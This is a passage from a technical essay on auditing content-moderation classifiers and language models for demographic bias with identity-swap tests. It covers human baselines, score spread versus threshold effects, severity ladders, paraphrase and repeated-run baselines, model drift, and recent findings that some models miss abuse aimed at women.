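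Different people should rate the two versions, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose of the test and try to be consistent. The comparison also requires many ratings. With ten raters for each version, the human gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.21, so the true gap could easily be zero. Averaging over 100 similar pairs with separate raters would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

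More ratings cannot correct a bias that the raters share. Suppose the warranted difference is really 0.05, but the raters judge sentences about one group too harshly and produce a gap of 0.20. Subtracting their gap from the classifier's gap of 0.30 gives an excess of 0.10, although the classifier's true bias is 0.25. This is a serious risk because classifiers learn from human labels and may have picked up the same prejudice. If the raters instead understate a real difference in meaning, the calculation will exaggerate the classifier's bias.

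Choosing experts, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did, may reduce prejudice, but a small group of experts can share a mistaken view too. Raters from the groups that the sentences mention could help reveal such mistakes if the auditor reports disagreements rather than just averaging the ratings.

Human ratings also don't correct for markedness. Raters would presumably find "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" equally harmless, so the human gap would be zero and any effect of the unusual phrase would remain in the excess gap.

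### Should attacks on more vulnerable groups score higher?

Raters may also disagree because they favor different policies. Some think the same insult is more serious when it targets a vulnerable group, while others think it should count equally against anyone. The table shows how this disagreement affects the excess gap if the first view implies a warranted difference of 0.20.

| Policy | Excess gap if the classifier's gap is 0.30 | Excess gap if the classifier's gap is 0 |
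|---|---|---|
| The same attack is equally serious for every group | 0.30 | 0 |
| The attack is more serious when it targets the vulnerable group | 0.10 | −0.20 |

Wang and colleagues argue for taking vulnerability into account because they think an offensive statement does more harm if it targets a marginalised group and reinforces an existing stereotype. For example, they consider a joke about Africans taking out loans to buy food more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. Relative harm matters even if both jokes break the rules, because moderators have to decide which cases to escalate and how much human attention to give each. Garg and colleagues likewise warn that requiring equal predictions can harm the more vulnerable group.

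The case for equal scores is that a person's group should not by itself determine how seriously a platform takes an attack on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that this principle protects against arbitrary discrimination. Scoring by vulnerability also requires someone to rank groups, and the ranking would vary from place to place. Christians are a majority in the United States but a persecuted minority in some other countries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark probably reflects Western norms and that people may reject the values behind it.

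The disagreement matters less for yes-or-no labels than for severity scores. An auditor doesn't have to rank gay and straight people to see that "That's so gay" uses a group as an insult and "That's so straight" does not. If a policy bans attacks on people for their religion, "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Christians" both break it, however much harm each does. An auditor can therefore avoid most of the dispute by testing yes-or-no labels on explicit attacks. For severity scores, the auditor has to state which policy the test assumes. If the audit checks whether a classifier follows the operator's policy, that policy should be the benchmark, even if the auditor thinks it unfair.

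This choice matters a great deal in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where a model must say which of two phrases is more harmful, or that they are equally harmful. The researchers set the correct answers according to their own values. Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 chose the phrase about the marginalised group in 13.1 percent of the pairs where that was the correct answer, GPT-5.6 in 27.1 percent and Kimi-K2.6 in 49.7 percent. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether group membership was relevant, the figures rose to 64.6, 43.6 and 78.6 percent.

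It is unclear why the extra question helped. The instructions included a principle of justice that favours the least advantaged, which may have suggested the expected answer. Replacing Kimi's answers to the first question with the wrong ones lowered its result only to 72.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the original low figures to a tendency to treat groups identically. That tendency would pass as fair in a swap test that required equal scores, but it is an error under Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

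## Does the unequal-variance problem carry over to classifiers?

Warranted differences affect a swap test in the same way that unequal averages affect a hiring test. The Heckman-Siegelman critique is that a gap can appear even when the averages are equal, if one group's unobserved qualities vary more than another's. No published study appears to have applied this critique to identity-term swaps, so the argument below is derived from the hiring model and is not an established result.

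Two papers come close to answering this question. One of them, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), models a decision-maker who ranks candidates by estimated quality. Both groups are equally good and the estimates are right on average, but they are noisier for one group. That group has the higher acceptance rate when the decision-maker accepts fewer than half of the candidates, and the lower rate when more than half are accepted. Other things being equal, a moderation system that sends the highest-scoring few percent of posts to human reviewers would therefore send too many posts about the group that the classifier scores least consistently.

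*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes five measures of bias and tests them on synthetic score distributions. In one, the scores for a group have the same averages as those for other text but a wider spread, and none of the five measures detects the difference. Borkan and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether such a difference matters.

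### What can vary when nothing is hidden

Unlike an employer who interviews a tester, a classifier that receives only a sentence has no information that the auditor lacks. A swap test therefore has no unobservables in the original sense.

What the auditor does not know in advance is how each identity term will combine with the words around it. The classifier's score for template t with group g has three parts:

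f(t, g) = s(t) + γ(g) + u(t, g)

Here s(t) is the severity of the template, γ(g) is the average amount by which naming the group raises or lowers the score, and u(t, g) is the interaction between that term and that template. The interaction averages zero across templates, but its standard deviation σ(g), the group's spread, can differ between groups. This spread takes the place of the unobservables in the hiring model.

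A term can have a wide spread because it has more than one meaning, as "straight" does, or because the training data contain few examples of it. Emelianov and colleagues likewise suggest that an algorithm's estimates for a group may be less precise because it has less data on that group.

A language model may also infer a different intent from the same words. Hy4 Preview, one of the models Wang and Song tested, did not label "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, and explained that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual". It labeled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. The phrase "like you" seems to have suggested a private quarrel only when the sentence was about women, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its label. If only some templates invite this reading, the scores for women will vary more than the scores for other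 groups.

### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Suppose that the interactions follow a bell curve and that the classifier flags any text with a score above c. Among templates of severity s, the share it flags for a group is

Φ[(s + γ − c)/σ]

This is the formula for callbacks with severity in place of résumé quality. The probability now comes from the choice of templates.

Suppose groups A and B both have no average shift, but the spread is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. The harmless templates average 0.5 below the threshold and the hateful ones 0.5 above it. The last row of the table shows a different explanation for B's results, in which B's scores have the same spread as A's but are 0.25 higher on average.

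| Group | Average shift | Spread | Harmless templates flagged | Hateful templates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| B, with a wider spread | 0 | 1.0 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| B, with higher scores | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 93.3% |

When the scores for sentences about B have a wider spread, the classifier wrongly flags almost twice as many harmless sentences about B and misses almost twice as many attacks on B. People can then discuss B less freely and B is less protected from abuse, even though B's name does not raise the score on average.

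An auditor who tests only harmless templates cannot tell the last two rows apart, which is a drawback of Garg and colleagues' advice to concentrate on harmless comments. An operator who assumed that B's scores were too high could lower them all by 0.5, bringing the flag rate on harmless sentences down to A's 15.9 percent. If the cause was actually a wider spread, the classifier would then catch only half of the attacks on B.

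Testing on hateful templates alone has the same weakness. Wang and Song found missed abuse of women, which by itself could come from lower scores or from a wider spread. On harmless sentences, lower scores would reduce wrongful flags, while a wider spread would increase them.

### Is the gap real?

The sentences are identical apart from the term, so at the severity the auditor tested, the classifier really does flag more harmless speech about B. Equal average scores do not help users whose posts are removed.

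The case for calling this unfair is in one respect stronger than in hiring. An employer who thinks that a group's abilities vary more might be right, and could defend the decision as a judgement about productivity. But if every version of a template deserves the same label, a classifier's wider spread for one group reflects its lower accuracy for that group, not a fact about the group.

The result does not generalise to other severities, however. The table extends the example, keeping the spreads at 0.5 and 1.0.

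| Average score relative to the threshold | A flagged | B flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | +2.3 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | +13.6 |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| +0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 |
| +1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | −13.6 |
| +2 | 99.997% | 97.7% | −2.3 |

An auditor could truthfully report a 15-point gap in either direction, or no gap, by choosing different templates. Neumark's objection to variance effects in hiring studies therefore applies here, because the size and sign of the gap depend on the standardisation level. This classifier over-flags group B only on text below the threshold.

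The top row matters most for an operator whose users post mainly harmless text. The gap there is only 2.3 points, but the classifier would wrongly flag about 700 sentences about B for every one about A. To estimate the effect on users, the auditor has to weight each severity level by how often it occurs in real posts about each group.

### Comparing scores instead of labels

The threshold creates the problem, so the simplest remedy is to measure the output before the threshold applies. Neumark notes that identification is simpler in studies of continuous outcomes, such as the prices car dealers quote. The difference between two groups' average scores equals the difference in γ, whatever their spreads.

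Scores also let the auditor measure the spread directly, which a hiring researcher with only callbacks cannot do. For each group, the auditor fits a line to the scores plotted against an independent rating of each template's severity. The height of the line shows the average shift, its slope shows how much the score changes with severity, and the scatter around it shows the spread.

The average gap in the example is zero, so an auditor who reports only that gap would still miss the problem. The counterfactual token fairness gap would be about 0.89 if the interactions for A and B are independent, but it would not show which group's scores were erratic. One of Borkan and colleagues' measures does show this when the spread is wide enough to cause errors. It is the probability that a random toxic text about a group scores higher than a random harmless text about the same group, which in the example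 is 92 percent for A and 76 percent for B.

Probabilities need to be converted to log-odds first, because the probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.95 to 0.97 is a larger change in log-odds (0.53) than moving from 0.50 to 0.60 (0.41), even though the change in probability is one fifth the size.

Researchers already use ratings in this way to audit hiring by language models. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, less often if a 4 was enough, and about equally often if a 3 was enough. More widely spread ratings for Black and Hispanic applicants could produce this reversal, but so could real differences in qualifications, and the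 estimates were imprecise. Gaebler and colleagues then swapped the names and other signs of race and sex in each application and compared average ratings, which avoids choosing a pass mark but would not reveal a difference in spread.

Scores cannot replace labels entirely, because users experience the label, and a small shift in scores may never move a text across the threshold. Borkan and colleagues point out that operators apply different thresholds to the same scores or use them to rank comments, so an audit at one threshold may not describe how another operator's system behaves. The auditor should report both the scores and the flag rates over a range of thresholds.

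### Testing a ladder of severities

The second remedy is to run the swap test at several severities, from clearly harmless text through borderline cases to explicit threats. This works even if the classifier returns only labels. Evidence from related tests suggests that results from a single severity can be very misleading.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven language models assign priorities to emergency calls and varied the suspect's religious appearance, sex or race. In six of the fifteen scenarios, these changes made almost no difference. All six described violence in progress, and every model gave them the priority level reserved for such events. The other nine scenarios produced all the measured bias, so an audit that used only stabbings and hostage situations would have found almost none.

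*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) had the same problem with yes-or-no decisions. Many of its request templates got near-certain answers regardless of who was asking, so it also separately reported the effect of demographic details for the non-extreme requests.

Toxicity scores show a similar pattern. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reports a test on 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, in which a pronoun in each comment was replaced with the names of controversial public figures. The more toxic the original comment, the less the names changed its score, with a correlation of −0.48. This may be partly because the scale is compressed near 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that changing the name could flip roughly 10 to 40 percent of the toxic labels, depending on the threshold, and the share remained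 high at high thresholds. Names of individuals are not identity terms, but the test works in the same way.

An auditor who can see the scores can get much of the benefit of a ladder without writing more templates. Raising the threshold by one unit has the same effect on flag rates as lowering every template's severity by one unit, if the interactions are similar at both severities. They may not be, since threats and mild complaints use different words, so the auditor still needs some templates at each level.

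The Measuring Hate Speech collection provides a ready-made ladder of severity. Human annotators answered ten questions about each of its 50,070 social media comments, covering steps from disrespect and insult to dehumanisation, violence and genocide. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) put the same questions to nine language models for 5,990 of the comments. The models ranked the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but needed stronger evidence before labelling a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. Steps that are evenly spaced for people may therefore be uneven for a model, so the auditor should check where each step falls relative to the model's threshold.

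Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated whether each model was stricter or more lenient when a comment targeted a particular group, after allowing for the human rating of the comment. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

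Their statistical model gives each group a single shift, γ, and has no term for the spread of its scores. If a group's scores were more erratic but not shifted, the model could still estimate a nonzero γ. This would look like strictness if most comments about the group were below the threshold, and like leniency if most were above it. The shifts found for Muslims and gay people may well be real, but estimating them separately for mild and severe comments would make that clearer.

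### Fitting the heteroskedastic model

The third remedy is Neumark's correction, with template severity in place of applicant quality. A heteroskedastic probit fitted to the labels would estimate each group's spread, assuming that severity counts equally for every group.

The assumption that severity carries equal weight for both groups is hard to defend for text. Suppose the spread is 0.5 for both groups, but the classifier gives severity half as much weight when a sentence mentions B. The harmless templates for B then average 0.25 below the threshold instead of 0.5, and the hateful ones 0.25 above it. The flag rates are 30.9 and 69.1 percent, the same as when B's spread was twice A's. The heteroskedastic model would therefore estimate that B's spread is twice A's and that there is no penalty, even though the classifier is discounting evidence of abuse against B, which most people would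 call bias.

Scores would distinguish the two explanations, because the average scores for B would be closer to the threshold. Borkan and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in two versions of Perspective API. Harmless real comments that mentioned an identity group tended to score higher than other harmless comments, and toxic ones tended to score lower than other toxic comments. These were different comments about different groups, not swaps, so their content may explain some of the pattern. The pattern is still a reason to doubt that severity counts equally.

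Stereotypes make the assumption less plausible because they change how much particular cues matter for each group. The word "terrorist", for example, adds more to an attack on Muslims than to one on disabled people. An accurate classifier has to weight such cues differently for different groups, which would violate the assumption.

The auditor could run the overidentification test on several kinds of cue, such as threats, swearing and dehumanising comparisons, but stereotypes would probably make it fail. A failure would show that the correction is unreliable, but not whether the unequal weights were warranted. As in hiring, a pass would not rule out a uniform discount across cues. The correction is therefore least trustworthy for systems that return only labels, and other systems do not need it.

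### Moderators that return only a label

Many language-model moderators return only a label, or a label with a confidence stated in words or numbers. Stated confidence is an unreliable substitute for a score. Wang and Song asked their four models for a confidence between 0 and 1. The stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84 percent of the cases it got wrong, leaving little variation to show which sentences were close to its threshold.

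Some providers let users see the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) uses these probabilities to audit demographic bias, and also swaps the order of the answer options. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), changing this order altered between 22 and 63 percent of the base models' top answers in one set of cases.

How a model is queried can also change the bias itself. In the same study, one model's gender gap in judgements about harassment was 1.51 through an interface built for decisions and 0.69 through its ordinary text interface. The two interfaces may run different computations. An auditor who asks a model for ratings to get scores, when the operator's system uses labels, may therefore measure something the operator never uses.

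If only labels are available, the ladder can still be used but needs many templates. With all 96 of HateCheck's shared non-hateful templates at one severity, the 15-point gap in the example would have a standard error of about 6 points. Dividing the templates among four severities would leave 24 at each and raise the standard error to about 12 points, too large to detect the gap reliably.

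## Would any change of wording have moved the classifier as much?

A swap test can mislead even when both versions of a sentence deserve the same label. Replacing "gay people" with "Muslims" changes the group, but it also changes the number of words, the tokens the classifier receives and the term's frequency in the training data. Some classifiers change their output after almost any edit, so an auditor who tests one of them will find a "bias" between almost any two terms.

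Statisticians call such a swap a compound treatment, because it bundles the factor of interest with other changes. A medical trial that gave the drug by injection and the placebo as a pill would have the same problem. The bundling would be harmless if every way of delivering the treatment had the same effect, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. In a swap test, "Muslims", "Muslim people" and "followers of Islam" would all have to produce the same output for there to be a single effect of mentioning Muslims.

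### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues measure how much a model's output changes after a rewording that keeps the meaning, and attribute to the identity swap only the change beyond that. They used 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient whose gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

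A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The larger model changed fewer answers overall but showed clearer evidence of a gender effect. That effect was 1.4 percentage points. Without the paraphrase as a baseline, it would have been measured as 7.4 points.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap. In another experiment, a model judged whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens altered 6 percent of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60 percent altered 14 percent. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect. Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that each swap changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed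 the same share, allowing it up to 50 attempts. For a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache."

For each case *i*, the basic comparison is

Dᵢ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. A paired t-test checks whether D is above zero on average. This test is more sensitive than counting changed answers, because it includes shifts that leave the answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent. If the researchers expect an effect in a particular direction, they use a regression that keeps the sign of each change.

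They also checked that the method was neither too strict nor too lenient. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed in 87 percent of cases for one model and 96 percent for another, far above the paraphrase baseline. When they instead made the patient one year older, four of the five measures found no effect in the smaller model, and the fifth found an effect that was only just significant. In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent.

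Yang and colleagues then reanalysed data from earlier bias studies:

- **MedPerturb** tests whether gender and writing style affect advice to patients. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, and none concerned gender.
- **DiscrimEval** contains 70 decisions about people, such as whether to grant a request. The researchers compared a white 60-year-old man with people of another gender, race or age. None of the 14 comparisons was significant.
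- **Bias in Bios** contains real professional biographies. Here a gender effect survived. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40 percent.

Even this last effect rarely changed an answer, because the models were usually far from the point where their answer would switch. In one model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

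None of these tasks is content moderation, and no published moderation audit appears to use a paraphrase baseline. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tests commercial moderation services by swapping 34 pairs of neutral identity terms while keeping the rest of each sentence constant. This rules out the surrounding words as the cause of a score change, but another small edit might have moved the score as far. Wang and Song partly guard against this by comparing each group with six others on the same templates. If their models were unstable under any change of wording, the errors should be spread across the groups, but two of the models missed abuse of women in particular. The design still cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the word "women".

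Adding baseline edits to such a test would take little work. For the template "I really can't stand women like you", the auditor could change "really" to "truly" and keep the group the same, then compare how often this edit and the identity swap change the label.

### Repeated runs and the direction of changes

The simplest baseline is to submit the same text twice. Hosted language models may return different outputs for it, even at a temperature of zero. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models that rated the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale, using 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. One condition removed the name, gender and age from both versions, which made them identical.

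That condition was meant to remedy bias, but it also works as a baseline. Once those details are gone, the two descriptions should be identical, so any remaining differences come from running the model twice. The last column of the table gives the ratio of changes that made the woman's case less urgent to changes that made the man's case less urgent.

| Model | Ratings changed by swapping gender and name | Ratings changed with those details removed | Female-to-male ratio after the swap |
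|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute rates below 5 percent to chance, and they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. The middle column casts doubt on that conclusion for three of them. Nemotron changed its rating more often when the descriptions were identical than when the gender differed. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may be less certain when it isn't given the patient's age, but a fixed limit of 5 percent is clearly too low for some models.

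DeepSeek's results show why an auditor should check the direction of rating changes as well as their rate. Its ratings changed almost as often when the details were removed as when the gender was swapped, so a test that compared only these rates would find no gender effect. But after the gender swap, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2 percent of pairs and the man as less urgent in 3.8 percent, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points. With the details removed, the changes split evenly. Random instability would not consistently favour men, so the imbalance is good evidence of bias.

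The same point limits the DiscrimEval result. Yang and colleagues tested only whether demographic changes moved the model further than paraphrases did, not whether the demographic changes moved it consistently in one direction. In the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. If paraphrases raise the log-odds for some decisions and lower them for others, this average shift could reflect a real effect of race that these tests were not designed to detect.

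But paraphrases can also shift a model's output in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study in which GPT-2 Large, an early language model, decided whether to give patients pain treatment. Of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, 5 were significant after correction. Paraphrasing alone significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. An auditor should therefore subtract the average signed shift caused by paraphrases from the average shift caused by the swap.

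Repeated runs are also a weaker baseline than paraphrases, because a model can give the same answer to the same text every time and still react to trivial edits. On MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline. Some of this drop may come from the different statistics the two tests used.

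### Same-group swaps and invented words

A baseline edit can also replace the same word that the swap replaces. Young and Matthews did this by giving patients a different name typical of the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha". This changed 9.9 percent of DeepSeek's ratings, while changing the gender but keeping the name changed 11.0 percent. Again the rates are similar, but when the gender change altered the rating, DeepSeek rated the woman's case as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man's.

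For Gemini, changing only the name altered 18.5 percent of ratings and changing only the gender altered 19.2 percent, but changing both altered just 11.7 percent. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name and gender match. A simpler possible explanation is that much of the change came from switching hosting services. Young and Matthews ran the single changes through a different service from the main experiment, and appear to have compared the results with the main experiment's ratings of the original descriptions. Removing the name and gender but keeping the age also changed 18.0 percent of ratings, and the switch may explain why three quite different edits produced such similar rates.

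*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) compared how much several kinds of edit changed a search model's scores. The model scored how well short professional profiles matched queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" The table shows the average size of the change as a percentage of the average score for the pair.

| Edit to the profile | Example | Change in score |
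|---|---|---|
| Replace the name with an invented word | "Emily" to "Zephyrox" | 13.7% |
| Replace the name with a name associated with another race | "Emily" to "Lakisha" | 11.4% |
| Replace an institution | "Harvard" to "Stanford" | 4.7% |
| Replace an adjective | "dedicated" to "committed" | 3.4% |
| Replace a number | "ten" to another number | 1.5% |

A name swap moved the score nearly eight times as much as a new number, but less than an invented word, so whether its effect looks large depends on the baseline. Neither baseline is quite fair. A number matters little to whether the profile matches the query, while "Zephyrox" is stranger text than any real name and leaves the profile without a recognisable person. Kong used only five pairs of words for each kind of edit, so other words could give considerably different figures. A different name from the same group would be a better baseline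 than any of these edits, because it keeps both the group and the type of word the same.

### Is a paraphrase baseline too strict?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly. A "fairly intense" ache may sound worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably react to the difference. The baseline then includes justified changes in the model's output as well as instability, so a real effect of the swap must be larger to be detected. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the model ignores gender.

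In content moderation tests, even a few paraphrases that change a sentence's correct label can make the effect of an identity swap look smaller. Suppose that harmless rewording changes 2 percent of a classifier's labels and an identity swap changes 5 percent, a difference of 3 percentage points. If 1 in 50 paraphrases also changes the correct label, and the classifier changes its label to match, the baseline rises to about 4 percent and the apparent effect of the swap falls to about 1 point.

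An auditor can have the paraphrases checked before using them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) had one language model remove suspected superficial cues from texts without changing their meaning, while a second model checked each edit and returned faulty ones with comments. The second model may miss the same shifts in meaning as the first, so it is safer to have people label the paraphrases too, without seeing the originals, and to discard any whose label differs from the original's.

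A paraphrase can also be too lenient a comparison. Yang and colleagues match the number of tokens changed, but not their importance. In a hate speech test, the identity term determines whether the sentence attacks a protected group, so a classifier should give it more weight than a word like "really". Editing a minor word may therefore change the output less than replacing the identity term with a synonym would.

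The objection that paraphrases are too strict a comparison is weaker when the auditor looks at the direction in which the classifier's output shifts. Small accidental changes in meaning should make some sentences milder and others harsher, so they inflate the frequency of shifts more than the average shift. If the paraphrases do tend to soften the text, independent severity ratings can reveal it.

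### Several terms for each group

A swap test addresses the compound treatment more directly if it uses several terms for each group, as correspondence studies use several names. It could refer to one group as "Muslims", "Muslim people" and "followers of Islam", and to another as "Christians", "Christian people" and "followers of Christ". If scores differ much more between the groups than within each group, the particular words are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

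The gain in precision is easy to calculate. Suppose each term has its own effect on the score, unrelated to the group, and these effects have a standard deviation of τ. With K terms for each group, they add the following standard error to the gap between two groups:

τ × √(2/K)

If τ is 0.10, the standard error is 0.14 with one term per group, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with twenty. Adding templates does not reduce this error, because the same terms appear in all of them. With one term per group, the auditor cannot estimate τ.

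The analysis also has to treat the terms, not the individual outputs, as the sample. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. It used 36 names, three for each gender in each of six origins. Between two runs of the same model a year apart, the advantage of French over white American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. The p-value was below 0.001 when the 5,400 decisions in each run were treated as independent. It rose to 0.13, after correction for multiple testing, when the names were treated as the sample, because each origin had only six names.

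Adding terms to a test cannot remove a feature that all of a group's terms share. Kong tried to predict how each of 60 names affected part of the search score. Among names not used to fit the model, race and gender together explained about 11 percent of the variation in that effect, and short letter sequences explained about 13 percent. Names from the same group often have similar spellings, so the study could not separate the two explanations. Identity terms can have the same problem, for instance if every term for a small minority is rare.

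Auditors also have far fewer identity terms than names to choose from, and near-synonyms can differ in tone. "Homosexuals" sounds more clinical or hostile to many readers than "gay people", so it might be reasonable for a classifier to treat the two differently in some sentences. Auditors could pre-test terms for tone, as researchers do with names, and report the result for each term as well as the average.

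### Models that change after the audit

Baselines and extra terms make an audit more reliable for the model tested, but a provider that hosts a language model can later change or withdraw it. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the original audit.

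The fourth was a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still available under the same identifier. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. Taken together, the nine effects of gender, origin and university had changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant once the analysis treated the names as the sample and corrected for multiple testing. The advantage of founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change, which suggests that the difference over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs.

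It is unclear what had changed. OpenAI might have altered the model itself or only how it ran the model, and Facchini's 2025 records omit the version name that the service returned with each answer. Newer models could change faster. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks.

These were investment decisions, but moderation systems that rely on hosted models face the same risk. Facchini found that providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring models, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. An auditor of a moderation system should record the date, the model identifier and the full instructions, and should repeat the test when the provider announces a change and at regular intervals in between. Each repeat should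 also include the baseline edits, because an update can change a model's general sensitivity to wording without changing how it treats any group.

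## What have swap tests found in current moderation systems?

The most recent swap test of content moderation found that two of four language models missed hateful statements about women clearly more often than the same statements about other groups. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers, on 24 and 25 September 2026. Two larger studies from 2025 tested mainly American and European systems using pairs built differently, and their results only partly agree.

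### Missed abuse of women

Wang and Song's instructions used the term "hate speech" without defining it. The model returned a label, a confidence and a short reason for each sentence. All four models did well by the usual standard. The table gives their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) for the whole HateCheck test set. The other columns cover only the 325 hateful templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups. Excess errors are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

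| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates whose label changed with the group | Excess missed abuse of women | Excess missed abuse of immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

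MiniMax had the lowest overall accuracy but the smallest gap for women, so overall accuracy says little about equal treatment.

The gaps for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek are about 5.6 and 4 standard errors from zero. Both remain significant after a strict correction for the study's 56 intervals, which requires about 3.3 standard errors. GLM's gap for women and Hy4's gap for immigrants would not. For every other combination of model and group, the interval for missed abuse includes zero.

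Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, spread over 13 of HateCheck's 18 kinds of hateful content. Eight expressed strong negative emotion, four used profanity and three attributed bad qualities to women. Another nine were misspelled versions, so there were fewer than 32 separate failures. But one odd template is unlikely to have caused the gap, because the misses were spread over so many kinds of content.

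Wang and Song point out that one of the classifiers tested when HateCheck first appeared had the same weakness, and conclude that the weakness has persisted in newer models. But both tests used the same templates, so something about those sentences could also explain why the weakness appeared in both.

### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared the reasons a model gave for missing a statement about women and for catching the same statement about other groups. DeepSeek missed "I have so much disdain for these women", giving as its reason that the sentence expressed "personal disdain" and had no protected target. It caught the same sentence about trans people, giving as its reason disdain toward "transgender people as a group".

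The researchers sorted the reasons with automatic search patterns. The first matched reasons that denied the sentence was aimed at a group or treated it as personal, and the second matched reasons that mentioned a protected group or characteristic. A template showed a contrast if the reason for the missed version matched the first pattern and the reason for at least one caught version matched the second. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of 30 templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16 and GLM in 4 of 6. When these three models caught the same sentences about other groups, at most 7 percent of their reasons matched the first pattern.

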